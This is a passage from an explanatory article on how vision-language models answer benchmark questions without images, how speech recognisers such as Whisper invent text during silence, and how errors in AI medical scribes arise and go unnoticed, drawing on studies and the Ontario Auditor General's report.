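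Even after the correction, the models kept between a quarter and two thirds of their accuracy above chance when the images were removed, so many of these questions can be answered from the text. But the figures don't support one of the paper's main claims, that models always scored more points without images than the images added. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points.

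Video tests have a similar problem. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) reports that text alone contributed roughly 14 to 22 points to scores on three widely used tests. The video still improved every model's score.

### A chest X-ray test passed without X-rays

Asadi and colleagues also trained a language model that could not process images. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat the average radiologist by more than ten percentage points.

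This model can't have used an X-ray, so a high score on ReXVQA is not evidence that a model can read one. The questions and their answer options must contain patterns that give away many of the answers. Perhaps certain findings are usually correct when they appear among the options, or the wrong options differ in style from the right ones. The small model could learn such patterns from 100,000 examples, which a radiologist reading the X-rays would not have had.

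The result shows that a model can pass the test from the text alone, but the leading models also had the X-rays and may have used them.

### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that don't need a picture, test designers often tell a model that the picture is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the picture out. The instruction to guess lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on all three tests they tried. Accuracy was higher without the instruction in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, lower in five and equal in two.

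The researchers suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the test when it behaves as though a picture were present. If so, asking models to guess won't identify every question that they can answer without a picture.

There are simpler explanations. The added instruction asked the model to guess from its knowledge and write down a reason, and either request could have changed its behavior. The experiment tested only one model and didn't examine its internal activations. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference.

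### Removing the answerable questions

One proposed remedy, B-Clean, first gives every model in a comparison the whole test without images. It then removes each question that at least one model answered correctly. An optional step trains a text-only model on the test's patterns and also removes the questions it gets right. The models being compared then answer the remaining questions with the images.

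Using three models and no optional step, B-Clean removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of MicroVQA. Many of those questions may have been perfectly good. If three models each guessed at random among four options, the chance that at least one of them got a given question right would be

$$1-0.75^3\approx0.58$$

B-Clean would therefore discard about 58% of a four-option test and about 49% of a five-option test, even if the text contained no clues. With more models in the comparison, it would discard more questions by luck.

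The models' ranking changed on two of the three tests, but the top model did not change on any of them. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five of the 428 remaining questions. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are suitable for comparing the models used in the cleaning but should not be read as absolute measures.

Other researchers remove fewer questions. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) drops a question if a panel of models averages at least two thirds on it without the image, or if every model gets it right with the image. These two rules removed 30% of 386,324 questions from 43 tests. *MMGist* (2026) combines similar filters with expert review and keeps 7,262 of more than 23,000 questions.

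### Does a model use a picture when it has one?

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, called the Stanford study "damning" in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* argues that a high mirage score reflects on the test rather than on the model's ability to see. The second reading is closer to what the experiments measured. Asadi and colleagues themselves say they don't claim that models never use images.

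A model that gives the same answer with and without a picture may have ignored the picture, or it may have used the picture and reached the answer it would have guessed anyway. *Mirage Probes* (2026) also points out that you can't tell from the output alone whether a description came from the supplied image. One way to find out is to change the picture so that the right answer changes too.

The previous section described such a test, in which GPT-5.5 changed its text-only answer on 74% of the questions it had got wrong without the picture. B-Clean left only the MMMU-Pro questions that no model had answered correctly without the images. With the images, the three models scored between 67% and 73% on these questions. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so they must have used the images.

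On the cleaned MicroVQA, however, the models scored only 15% to 23%, where chance is 20%. Either the images helped very little on those questions, or the questions were unusually hard. B-Clean also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer or whose official answer is mistaken, because models tend to get those wrong without the image.

A cleaner design asks the same question about two pictures that have opposite right answers. A model without the pictures gets the same input both times, so if it gives the same valid answer twice, it is right exactly half the time. In *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), real pictures raised accuracy above this level by 30 to 36 points for three of the models. For a LLaVA model, the gain was only 3.7 points, within the margin of error.

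GPT-4o's results show why refusals should be counted separately. Without a picture, the model mostly didn't answer in the required A-or-B format, so it scored close to zero and the real pictures seemed to add 65.6 points. The gain was 15.6 points when the real pictures were compared with a plain grey picture instead of no picture.

### How much of the picture does a model need?

A model can use a picture without using the part that matters. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* describes a 2018 network that was meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital they came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's collection than in another's, so recognising the hospital was often enough to give the right answer.

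In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested what vision-language models need from a picture, mainly using POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. Discarding a random 75% of the image tokens lowered accuracy by only about three points in LLaVA-1.5 and a small Qwen3 model. The encoder had already mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens could contain some of what the discarded ones showed, which makes the small drop less surprising.

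The researchers therefore also altered the pictures. With no picture, all seven models scored between 50% and 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. With three quarters of the picture blacked out, they still scored between 76% and 81%. POPE scores depend on the picture, but a small part of it is often enough for a model to answer correctly.

Lan and colleagues then used pictures that did contain the object in question, but covered or replaced it. The table shows how often each model still said the object was there.

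| Model | Original picture | Object's pixels blacked out | Whole box around it blacked out | Object replaced by another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

Blacking out only the object's pixels leaves its outline, and a person might recognise a dog from a black, dog-shaped patch. Replacing the object with an unrelated one gives stronger evidence. If a baseball player's glove is replaced this way and a model still reports a glove, it is probably relying on the rest of the scene.

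Accuracy can also hide a weakening of the evidence. Lan and colleagues measured each model's preference for "yes" over "no":

$$\Delta=\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no})$$

If $\Delta$ falls from 3 to 0.5, the odds of "yes" fall from 20:1 to about 1.6:1, but the answer is still "yes", so the score doesn't change. The researchers found that covering the object reduced $\Delta$, often without changing the answer. They also let the models answer "unknown". With no picture, six of the seven models never chose it, and the other chose it 11% of the time.

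### Writing the question from the picture

Another approach is to remove the clues from the question. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 pictures from existing tests and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Gemini could use the original question or a series of smaller questions about the picture to write three of them, but had only the picture for the fourth and hardest.

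With the pictures present, five of the smaller open models scored 10% to 16% on the hardest questions, and the group that Singla and colleagues label proprietary scored 27% to 38%. These scores measure only accuracy, so they don't show how often the models guessed. They also don't cleanly separate open models from proprietary ones, because the best score, 42%, came from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and the group labelled proprietary includes another open model.

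To test for guessing, the researchers removed the pictures for six open models. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 9%. Even on the original questions, it fell from between 40% and 69% to between 5% and 9%. The question format probably explains much of the difference from the Stanford results. The Stanford tests were mostly multiple-choice, while scores this low suggest that these models had no list of options to guess from. Some of the wrong answers may also have been refusals.

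Several things could explain the low scores on the hardest questions. A Claude model rated the difficulty of these questions at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the originals. Human reviewers also corrected 42.8% of the answers Gemini wrote for these questions. Singla and colleagues scored the models against the corrected answers, but so many corrections suggest that some questions were hard to answer definitively.

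### One wrong detail in a long question

A model can use the picture and still miss one small detail. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by changing one item in an otherwise accurate question. For a picture of a cat by a door frame, one question is "Can you see cat and door frame?" and the other is "Can you see cat and pillar?" The right answer to the second is "No, but I can see cat and door frame", and the other four options include other objects that aren't in the picture.

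A model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly, so it can't score well by always agreeing or always objecting. With five options per question, random guessing succeeds on 1/5 × 1/5, or 4%, of the pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model answered correctly in one of the two versions of FINER. The last column is for questions with a false premise, such as asking what is next to the red rock when the rock is grey.

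| Model | Several objects | Several attributes | Several relations | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 25.3 | 13.0 | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 69.2 | 62.5 | 30.1 | 28.9 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 74.5 | 68.1 | 47.0 | 21.8 |
| InternVL3.5 14B, after extra training | 80.0 | 78.9 | 71.2 | 30.1 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 77.8 | 78.1 | 66.8 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.7 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 58.2 |

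The extra training used pairs of good and bad answers to similar questions about other pictures. It helped most with relations, such as whether one object is behind or next to another, but false premises remained difficult. It didn't lower the model's scores on six general tests.

Xiao and colleagues found that longer questions made errors more likely. They started with questions about a single absent object, then added more and more true details around a single false one. The accuracy of InternVL3.5 14B fell from about 80% to about 20%. The right answer was always "no", so a growing tendency to say "yes" to longer questions could also produce this drop.

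Asking about one detail at a time is safer in either case. Someone checking the handwritten cake recipe might ask whether it calls for flour, butter, two eggs and a teaspoon of baking powder. If only the amount of baking powder is wrong, the model may still say yes. Asking how much baking powder the recipe calls for doesn't suggest an answer.

Some of FINER's official answers may be wrong, because language models wrote the false details, another model checked that they weren't in the picture, and people reviewed only samples.

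### The same question about an altered picture

*FREAK* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contains realistic pictures that break common sense in one detail. An image generator produced an ordinary scene, and an editing program then changed part of it. One picture shows a traffic light with green at the top and red at the bottom. If the question were which light is at the top, the options would include the correct answer "green", the usual answer "red", another wrong answer, and a statement that the correct answer isn't listed. People checked every picture and question.

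The full test has 1,799 questions, some multiple-choice and some open. A hundred students, who answered about 18 questions each, got 86.7% right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 45.5% right and gave the common-sense answer 40.3% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 29.9%. Counting was the hardest task for every model, although most of the numbers were below six. All these models date from 2025, so the newest ones may do better.

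Yin and colleagues also gave models some of the same multiple-choice questions with the ordinary pictures. InternVL3 38B scored 93.6% on the ordinary pictures and 44.0% on the altered ones, and Qwen2.5-VL 32B scored 90.3% and 36.3%. An ordinary test would have included only ordinary pictures, where common sense gives the right answer, so both models would have seemed to read the details well.

Even when the models answered incorrectly, the altered details had some effect, but not enough to overcome the bias toward the common-sense answer. On those questions, replacing the ordinary picture with the altered one lowered the average probability of the common-sense answer by 11%, and the correct option gained more than either of the other two.

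## Why do speech recognisers write sentences nobody said?

Speech recognisers can make an error like the mirages in the previous section when they fill a pause with a fluent sentence that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often OpenAI's Whisper did this in 2023.

The researchers used interviews in which Americans talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it hard to speak. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran every segment through Whisper twice. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so they looked for segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than a human transcript, then checked these by hand.

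One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's two transcripts each added an instruction that would look normal in a recipe. The first was to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the second was about dipping sticks in egg wash.

The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The two runs of these segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and 38% of those contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false web address. The true rate of invention was probably higher than 1.4%, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

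### Pauses and other companies' recognisers

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers. The gap remained when Koenecke and colleagues compared speakers of similar age, education and background. They suspected that pauses explained the gap, since 41% of the average segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for other speakers.

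Their statistical analysis supports a modest link between pauses and invented text. Increasing the silent share from 15% to 41% raises the estimated odds of invented text by about 28%. Among speakers with aphasia, the segments with invented text were 42.4% silent and the rest were 40.6% silent. Pauses therefore probably explain only part of the gap between the groups.

In the spring, 83% of Whisper's runs on the 187 segments produced invented text. When Koenecke and colleagues ran them again in December 2023, only 12 segments still led to any. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, which they attribute to a Whisper update in November.

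They also tried six recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI on the 187 segments and found no comparable invented text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had picked these segments because Whisper failed on them. Another recogniser that failed on a random 1.4% of all the segments would, on average, fail on only two or three of the 187. Finding no failures in six recognisers suggests that they failed less often than Whisper, but they may still have failed on other segments.

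### When the sound carries little evidence

Bayes' rule, a formula for combining evidence with an expectation, shows what happens when a recording contains nothing useful:

$$P(w\mid\text{sound})=\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{v}P(\text{sound}\mid v)\,P(v)}$$

Here $P(w)$ is the language prior for the word $w$, and $v$ runs over all the possible words. As with the faded photographs of bananas, the prior has more influence when the evidence is weaker. Suppose the odds from the text alone are 20 to 1 for "thank" over "flour". The hum of a refrigerator fits both words equally badly, so the odds stay at 20 to 1. Whisper doesn't calculate the two factors separately, but its decoder also relies more on the language prior when the audio evidence is weak.

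A speech recogniser should respond to a hum by producing the end marker at once, without writing any text. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, a preprint from the Malaysian company Scicom, Zolkepli (2026) argues that Whisper is worst at stopping, because its training taught it to write fluent text.

The invented text often resembles online captions. After one speaker's line about Cinderella dancing with the prince, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" Whisper's training data came from the internet, where many videos end with such a phrase. Zolkepli combined public lists of Whisper's inventions into a single list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages, including the Malay for "thank you for watching" and the Russian for "to be continued". On a set of real recordings with no voice in them, 54% of Whisper large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list.

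A recogniser that loses information from the audio doesn't always write fluent sentences. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled the last part of the encoder in two Conformer recognisers, one using CTC and the other a transducer. The output became garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs they judged was fluent invented text. This may be because both designs rely less on a language-modelling decoder than Whisper does. However, a disabled encoder is a different fault from a silent recording, so the result may not apply to silence.

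Recognisers also rely on the surrounding words and sounds when the speech is clear. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, replaced the sound of one word in a recording with silence and measured how much less probable the right word became:

$$\text{contribution}=\log\frac{p(w\mid\text{earlier text, full recording})}{p(w\mid\text{earlier text, recording without }w)}$$

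For a word with several tokens, they averaged this over the tokens. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the ratio is only 1.5, so the word's own sound mattered little. If it falls to 0.01, the ratio is 90.

In six models, including Whisper, the ratio was 2 or less for 33% to 49% of the words that the model had transcribed correctly. When the models transcribed the edited recordings, they still wrote 76% to 83% of the targets in the fifth with the lowest contributions, although the sound of those words was gone. They wrote only about 1% of the targets in the fifth with the highest contributions.

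The models could still have been using the recording, since the neighbouring sounds were still there and a person could often fill the same gap. But a model can have a low word error rate without depending strongly on each word's sound. Granite Speech 4.1 had the lowest average error rate of the six models, 5.2%, and one of the highest shares of correct words with a low contribution, 44%.

### Why published rates differ so much

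Tests on recordings without speech give much higher rates of invented text than Koenecke and colleagues found. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such recordings. Zolkepli tested the same version on 42 clips of background noise and on larger sets of music and other sounds. The table compares some results.

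| Study | Recordings | What counts as an error | Whisper's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Interviews cut into sentences | Invented text that people confirmed | 1.4% |
| Barański and colleagues, 2025 | Recordings without speech | Any text | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of background noise | Words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
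| Zolkepli | 1,168 other sounds without speech | Words | 89.9% |

The rate on the 42 clips depends on whether a lone full stop counts. It may also depend on how the program runs Whisper. Zolkepli switched off the retries that Whisper's own program makes when a transcript looks suspicious, and he notes that some popular software that runs models omits several of Whisper's other safeguards.

The choice of recordings matters even more. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on samples from several collections and searched the transcripts for two signs of trouble: long runs of a repeated token, and words where a separate detector found no voice. He found these signs in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube sounds with heavy background noise, but in only 0.01% of clips from a collection of carefully read speech. The rate was 0.41% in another collection, which contained YouTube videos and podcasts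 cut to include only speech. A developer who tests a recogniser only on clips cut this way could easily conclude that it almost never invents anything.

Rates per recording are higher still. Fortune (2024) reported that a University of Michigan researcher found invented text in eight of every ten Whisper transcripts of public meetings he inspected. This is compatible with the 1.4% figure, because if each ten-second stretch had an independent 1.4% chance of containing invented text, a 19-minute recording would have an 80% chance of containing some.

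### Other and newer recognisers

The problem also affects recognisers from companies other than OpenAI. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven recognisers on 57,390 clips of company earnings calls. Four were versions of OpenAI's Whisper, including one modified by others, and three came from NVIDIA. They selected the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most. Paid annotators compared 3,611 of these clips with the transcripts and marked words that matched no sound in the clip, as distinct from misheard words.

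Each recogniser invented text in between 21% and 44% of the selected clips. These clips were unusually hard, so the figures are not everyday rates. Counting only the errors in these clips, Whisper large-v3 invented or wrongly repeated text in at least 1.5% of the whole collection, and NVIDIA's Parakeet did so in at least 2.1%.

Many of the inventions were short. Thirteen words and phrases, including "okay" and "thank you", appeared among the inventions of all seven recognisers. Parakeet mostly added such fillers, and its ten most common ones made up 83% of its inventions. But GPT-4o mini rated over a quarter of Parakeet's inventions as severe, meaning that they changed or contradicted what the speaker meant.

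An otherwise accurate transcript can also contain invented text. Barański and colleagues found some in transcripts with a word error rate of only 6.25%, or one error in 16 words. Adding "not" to a 16-word sentence about a patient's medicines would give the same error rate and reverse the meaning.

Replacing Whisper's decoder with a full language model doesn't remove the problem. In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several such recognisers on 1,000 clips of noise, including machine hum and wind. (The title refers to whispered speech, not to OpenAI's model.) Qwen3-ASR and ByteDance's Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the clips, Fun-ASR for 29.3%, and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio for 35.5%.

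The researchers' own model produced text for 4.5% of the clips. It estimates how reliable each slice of sound is and adjusts the language model's attention accordingly. It had also trained on hundreds of hours of pure noise, so the estimates may not account for the whole improvement. Xu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, built the test and chose clips likely to cause false transcripts. A few of the clips may contain very faint speech. They didn't run OpenAI's Whisper on the test, so the results can't show whether recognisers with full language models produce more or less false text than Whisper.

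OpenAI has since built new recognisers, and in an internal test with noise and silence it measured about 90% fewer hallucinations in a December 2025 model than in Whisper v2. Outsiders can't check this figure without the test recordings. OpenAI plans to shut down its hosted version of Whisper on February 26, 2027, but anyone can still run the downloadable versions. Zolkepli counted about 4.6 million downloads a month for one of them, large-v3.

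### Quieter models that delete real speech

One remedy is to train a recogniser to write nothing when a recording contains no speech. The Malaysian developer Mesolitica included such recordings when it fine-tuned turbo, a smaller version of Whisper. In Zolkepli's tests, the new model wrote words for 9.3% of the non-speech sounds, while the original turbo did so for 80.7%.

The new model also left out much of what people said. The model correctly transcribed phrases such as "thank you for watching" 41.1% of the time when a clip contained them, down from 68.0%. When a clip contained deliberately repeated speech, the model wrote nothing 58% of the time. It seems to have learned to write less in general rather than to tell speech from noise.

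Zolkepli tried to teach the model this distinction by using the same phrases in both situations. Some training clips contained noise that had led Whisper to write "thank you for watching", and the correct transcript was empty. In others, a synthetic voice spoke the phrase, and the correct transcript was the phrase itself. The model can't get both kinds of clip right by favouring or avoiding the phrase, so it has to use the sound.

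He fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 ways, each with and without 22,845 of these spoken phrases. Adding them reduced the words written on recordings with no voice in 31 of the 33 comparisons and improved the transcription of spoken phrases in 32. The table shows the comparison that includes his preferred model. All figures are percentages, and higher is better only in the "spoken phrases" column.

| Model | Wrote words on voice-free recordings | Transcribed spoken phrases | English word error rate | Character error rate, 58 languages |
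|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9 | 69.8 | 3.5 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuned without the spoken phrases | 15.0 | 51.1 | 4.1 | 68.0 |
| Fine-tuned with the spoken phrases | 47.8 | 82.7 | 4.1 | 39.8 |

The voice-free recordings in the table are ones Whisper had already failed on, which is why the original model scores so badly. The original produced words for 26 of the 42 clips of background noise, while the preferred model did so for only one.

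This pair is one of the two exceptions in which the model without the spoken phrases was quieter, because it missed nearly half of the phrases. The model with them did better than the original on both measures but made more errors in English and across the 58 languages. A company that transcribes calls in several languages would need to check each language before adopting the model.

It is also unclear how much the matching phrases contributed. Without the spoken clips, a model that always wrote nothing would have been right on 77% of the training examples, because their transcripts were empty. With the clips, that fell to 47%. Adding the same number of ordinary spoken sentences might have helped as well, but Zolkepli didn't test this. The spoken phrases in his test were synthetic too, so the improvement on real voices could be smaller.

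### How the fault can pass to other models

Developers often train a recogniser on transcripts that an older one produced. They trained Distil-Whisper, a smaller and faster version of Whisper, this way, as well as Kotoba-Whisper, a Japanese version. NVIDIA used Whisper to help build Granary, a collection of speech in 25 languages, then trained newer versions of its Canary and Parakeet recognisers on it.

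The developers know that Whisper invents text, so they filter out suspicious transcripts. If Whisper writes "thank you for watching" for ten seconds of music, the filter deletes the example, and the new model doesn't learn that mistake. But the new model also never trains on the music paired with an empty transcript, which could teach it to write nothing. Zolkepli argues that the new model can therefore inherit Whisper's behaviour on silence even if every transcript it trains on is correct.

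A filter that compares two recognisers also fails when both invent the same phrase. If both write "thank you" over the same pause, their transcripts match, and the phrase stays in the training data. The overlap that Barański and colleagues found makes this plausible for short, common phrases.

The argument is reasonable, but Zolkepli didn't measure the fault in any of these newer models. NVIDIA included recordings without speech when it trained the newer Canary, so that model did get examples of when to write nothing. The shared phrases are weak evidence of inheritance, because recognisers could learn "thank you" separately from similar recordings. A developer who trains on Whisper's transcripts can check for the fault by running the finished model on an hour of music and room noise.

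### Following the words and neglecting the voice

Audio-language models, which answer questions about a recording, can transcribe every word correctly and still miss how the speaker said it. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with emotions. In one part of the test, actors spoke neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in happy, angry, sad and other voices. The models chose the speaker's emotion from a list, where random guessing would score 12.5%.

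Five models scored between 16.5% and 34.9% at identifying emotion from the sound alone, and they often chose "neutral". When they were also given the transcript, which added no information about the emotion, Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell from 34.0% to 19.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 34.9% to 41.7%, so a transcript doesn't always make a model rely less on the voice.

The models also did poorly on laughs, sighs and other sounds without words. They scored 16% to 23%, while always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 32.6%. These clips had no words to outweigh the voice, so part of the problem must be that the models get too little information about emotion from the sound. The fall in Qwen2.5-Omni's score is better evidence that words can outweigh the voice.

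In sarcastic lines from television shows, the voice contradicts the words. Given only the audio, none of the five models scored above the 39.0% they would have got by always choosing the most common emotion. When also given the transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.6% and two Qwen models scored 39.1%. With or without the transcript, the models often answered "ridicule", which suggests that they detected the conflict but not the emotion behind it. All these models date from 2025. Chen and colleagues tested them on short clips without the surrounding conversation, which might have helped.

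## Where do these errors do harm, and why are they hard to notice?

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. It can mishear a word, as any speech recogniser can, and it can omit or invent information when it turns the conversation into a note.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province chose the scribes it recommends. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran their scribes on the recordings and sent back the notes, which medical professionals checked.

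Supply Ontario approved 20 vendors, although the evaluators had found mistakes in notes from all of them. Nine systems invented information, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

One invented line was "no masses found", though nobody in the recording had discussed masses. The line looks ordinary in a medical note, so a doctor who reads it later could take it for an examination result and see less reason to check for a lump.

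Accuracy made up 20 of the 530 points in the scoring, or about 4%, while a business presence in Ontario made up 30%. Bidders needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any one criterion. A vendor with zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still have scored 437. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future, but it rejected the auditor's recommendation to give these criteria more weight.

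The audit counts systems, not notes, so its figures are not error rates. If all 20 systems were equally likely to invent something, and nine of them did so in at least one of two notes, the chance $p$ for a single note would follow from

$$1-(1-p)^2=\frac{9}{20}$$

which gives about 26%. Two recordings are too few to rely on that number. One unclear drug name could also explain many of the 12 wrong drugs, since every system received the same audio. On the other hand, the vendors worked out of the evaluators' sight. They signed statements that they hadn't edited the notes, but nothing stopped them from running a recording several times and sending the best result.

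### The government's reply and the audit's critics

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors arose in testing, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). He added that scribes save doctors about five hours of clerical work a week. According to the broadcaster CHCH, he also said that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision.

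However, the auditor said around 5,000 Ontario doctors were already using the scribes, as Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* reports. Provincial guidelines told these doctors to review the notes, but the software wasn't required to make them confirm that they had. Officials said they knew of no harm to patients, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. I don't find that very reassuring, because this kind of harm is hard to trace. If a note omits a patient's depression and the next doctor doesn't ask about it, any resulting harm may never be connected to the note.

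Will Falk, a health-care consultant, criticised the audit in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), arguing that the tested systems dated from 2024, that the industry had known for years that scribes hallucinate, and that every serious deployment assumes a doctor will review the notes. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) applies the findings to tools in use up to the summer of 2025. But the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, so the tests must have been earlier, as Falk says.

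Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes, think the coverage focused on the wrong finding. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they say the most significant finding is that Supply Ontario relied on vendors' own claims. Their point still holds despite Falk's criticism, because better scribes wouldn't fix a process that barely checked them.

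### Do newer scribes still make these mistakes?

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes in June and August 2026. The 142 consultations, some recorded with actors as patients and some written for the study, produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors. That model and one from another company then tried to refute each finding, and a third model settled disagreements.

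By this method, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. Access to patient records, which the scribes lacked, might have prevented some invented names and dates. Excluding those two types of error, 24.8% of the notes contained at least one error.

Some of the errors concerned medicines. One patient could take up to two 500-milligram paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. Another note listed cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, instead of Cetraben, a skin cream. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

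The 31.3% depends on what counts as an error. In a sample of the notes, the share with at least one error ranged from 28% to 97% under the different standards Fox and colleagues tried. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But both also upheld every proposed error they were shown that the AI models had rejected. Either the models were strict or the clinicians tended to agree with whatever they were asked to check. The study can't show whether scribes have improved since Ontario's test, but it shows that the problem isn't confined to 2024.

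### Which errors would a doctor catch?

Some errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg", which means "plant care". A doctor would probably notice that before signing. A mistaken "cetirizine" is harder to catch because it is a real medicine and appears where the reader expects one.

Errors are even harder to notice when a scribe records a plan as something that has already happened. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, the patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note listed it as done by the clinic that day. Two of the three scribes also recorded physical examinations in telephone consultations. Such a note can make medical sense throughout, so the reader has to remember the appointment to find the mistake.

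Omissions are hard to notice because there is no wrong text to see. Automatic checkers have the same difficulty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI models do little better than chance at spotting what a note has left out.

The best evidence from real appointments comes from Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. At a Californian health system in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18.0% of those drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%, and 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

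The physicians found these errors because the study had asked them to look. In everyday use, they left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. They may still have reviewed those notes, since 68% of the assessed drafts had no problems, so we can't tell from the number of edits whether a doctor read a note carefully.

Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, conclude that the published evidence doesn't show whether clinicians catch the errors in AI-written notes. They also cite research on automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output too little. Doctors' review of the notes is therefore a safeguard whose effect nobody has measured.

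Suppose a doctor has 20 appointments a day and 5.3% of the drafts contain a potentially serious error. If she catches 90% of these errors, one gets into the records about every nine working days, compared with about every two if she catches half.

### When the user can't check the original

A doctor who reviews a draft note was at least at the appointment. In the Californian study, physicians usually assessed the draft about four hours afterwards. A specialist who reads the same note a year later has only the text.

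A blind person may be unable to check a description by sight. Suppose a blind man photographs a box of tablets, and the model reads "one tablet twice a day" as "two tablets twice a day". Both are common instructions, so the wrong one sounds plausible. He can take another photograph, try a different app or phone the pharmacist, but he would first need a reason to doubt the answer.

Users can often see a medical image but can't interpret it. If an upload failed without warning, a model might diagnose melanoma without having received an image, as Gemini 3 Pro did in the Stanford mirage experiments. A dermatologist could compare the diagnosis with the photograph on her screen, but a worried patient would probably read the diagnosis without checking it.

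A study from the New York Institute of Technology tested five models on a single brain scan, so it can show that mistakes are possible in this field, but not how often any of the models makes them.

With documents, the original is usually available, but people use a model to avoid reading it. If a model silently corrected a pupil's sum, as most leading models did with the boy's 110, a teacher who trusted it would mark a wrong answer as right.

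A robot's mistakes are easier to see. In simulation, the robot model π0.5 sometimes carried out a familiar task instead of the one requested. Someone standing near a real robot would notice if it picked up the wrong object, though perhaps too late to stop it. These examples of images, documents and robots all come from tests, so they show how harm could happen but aren't evidence that it has.

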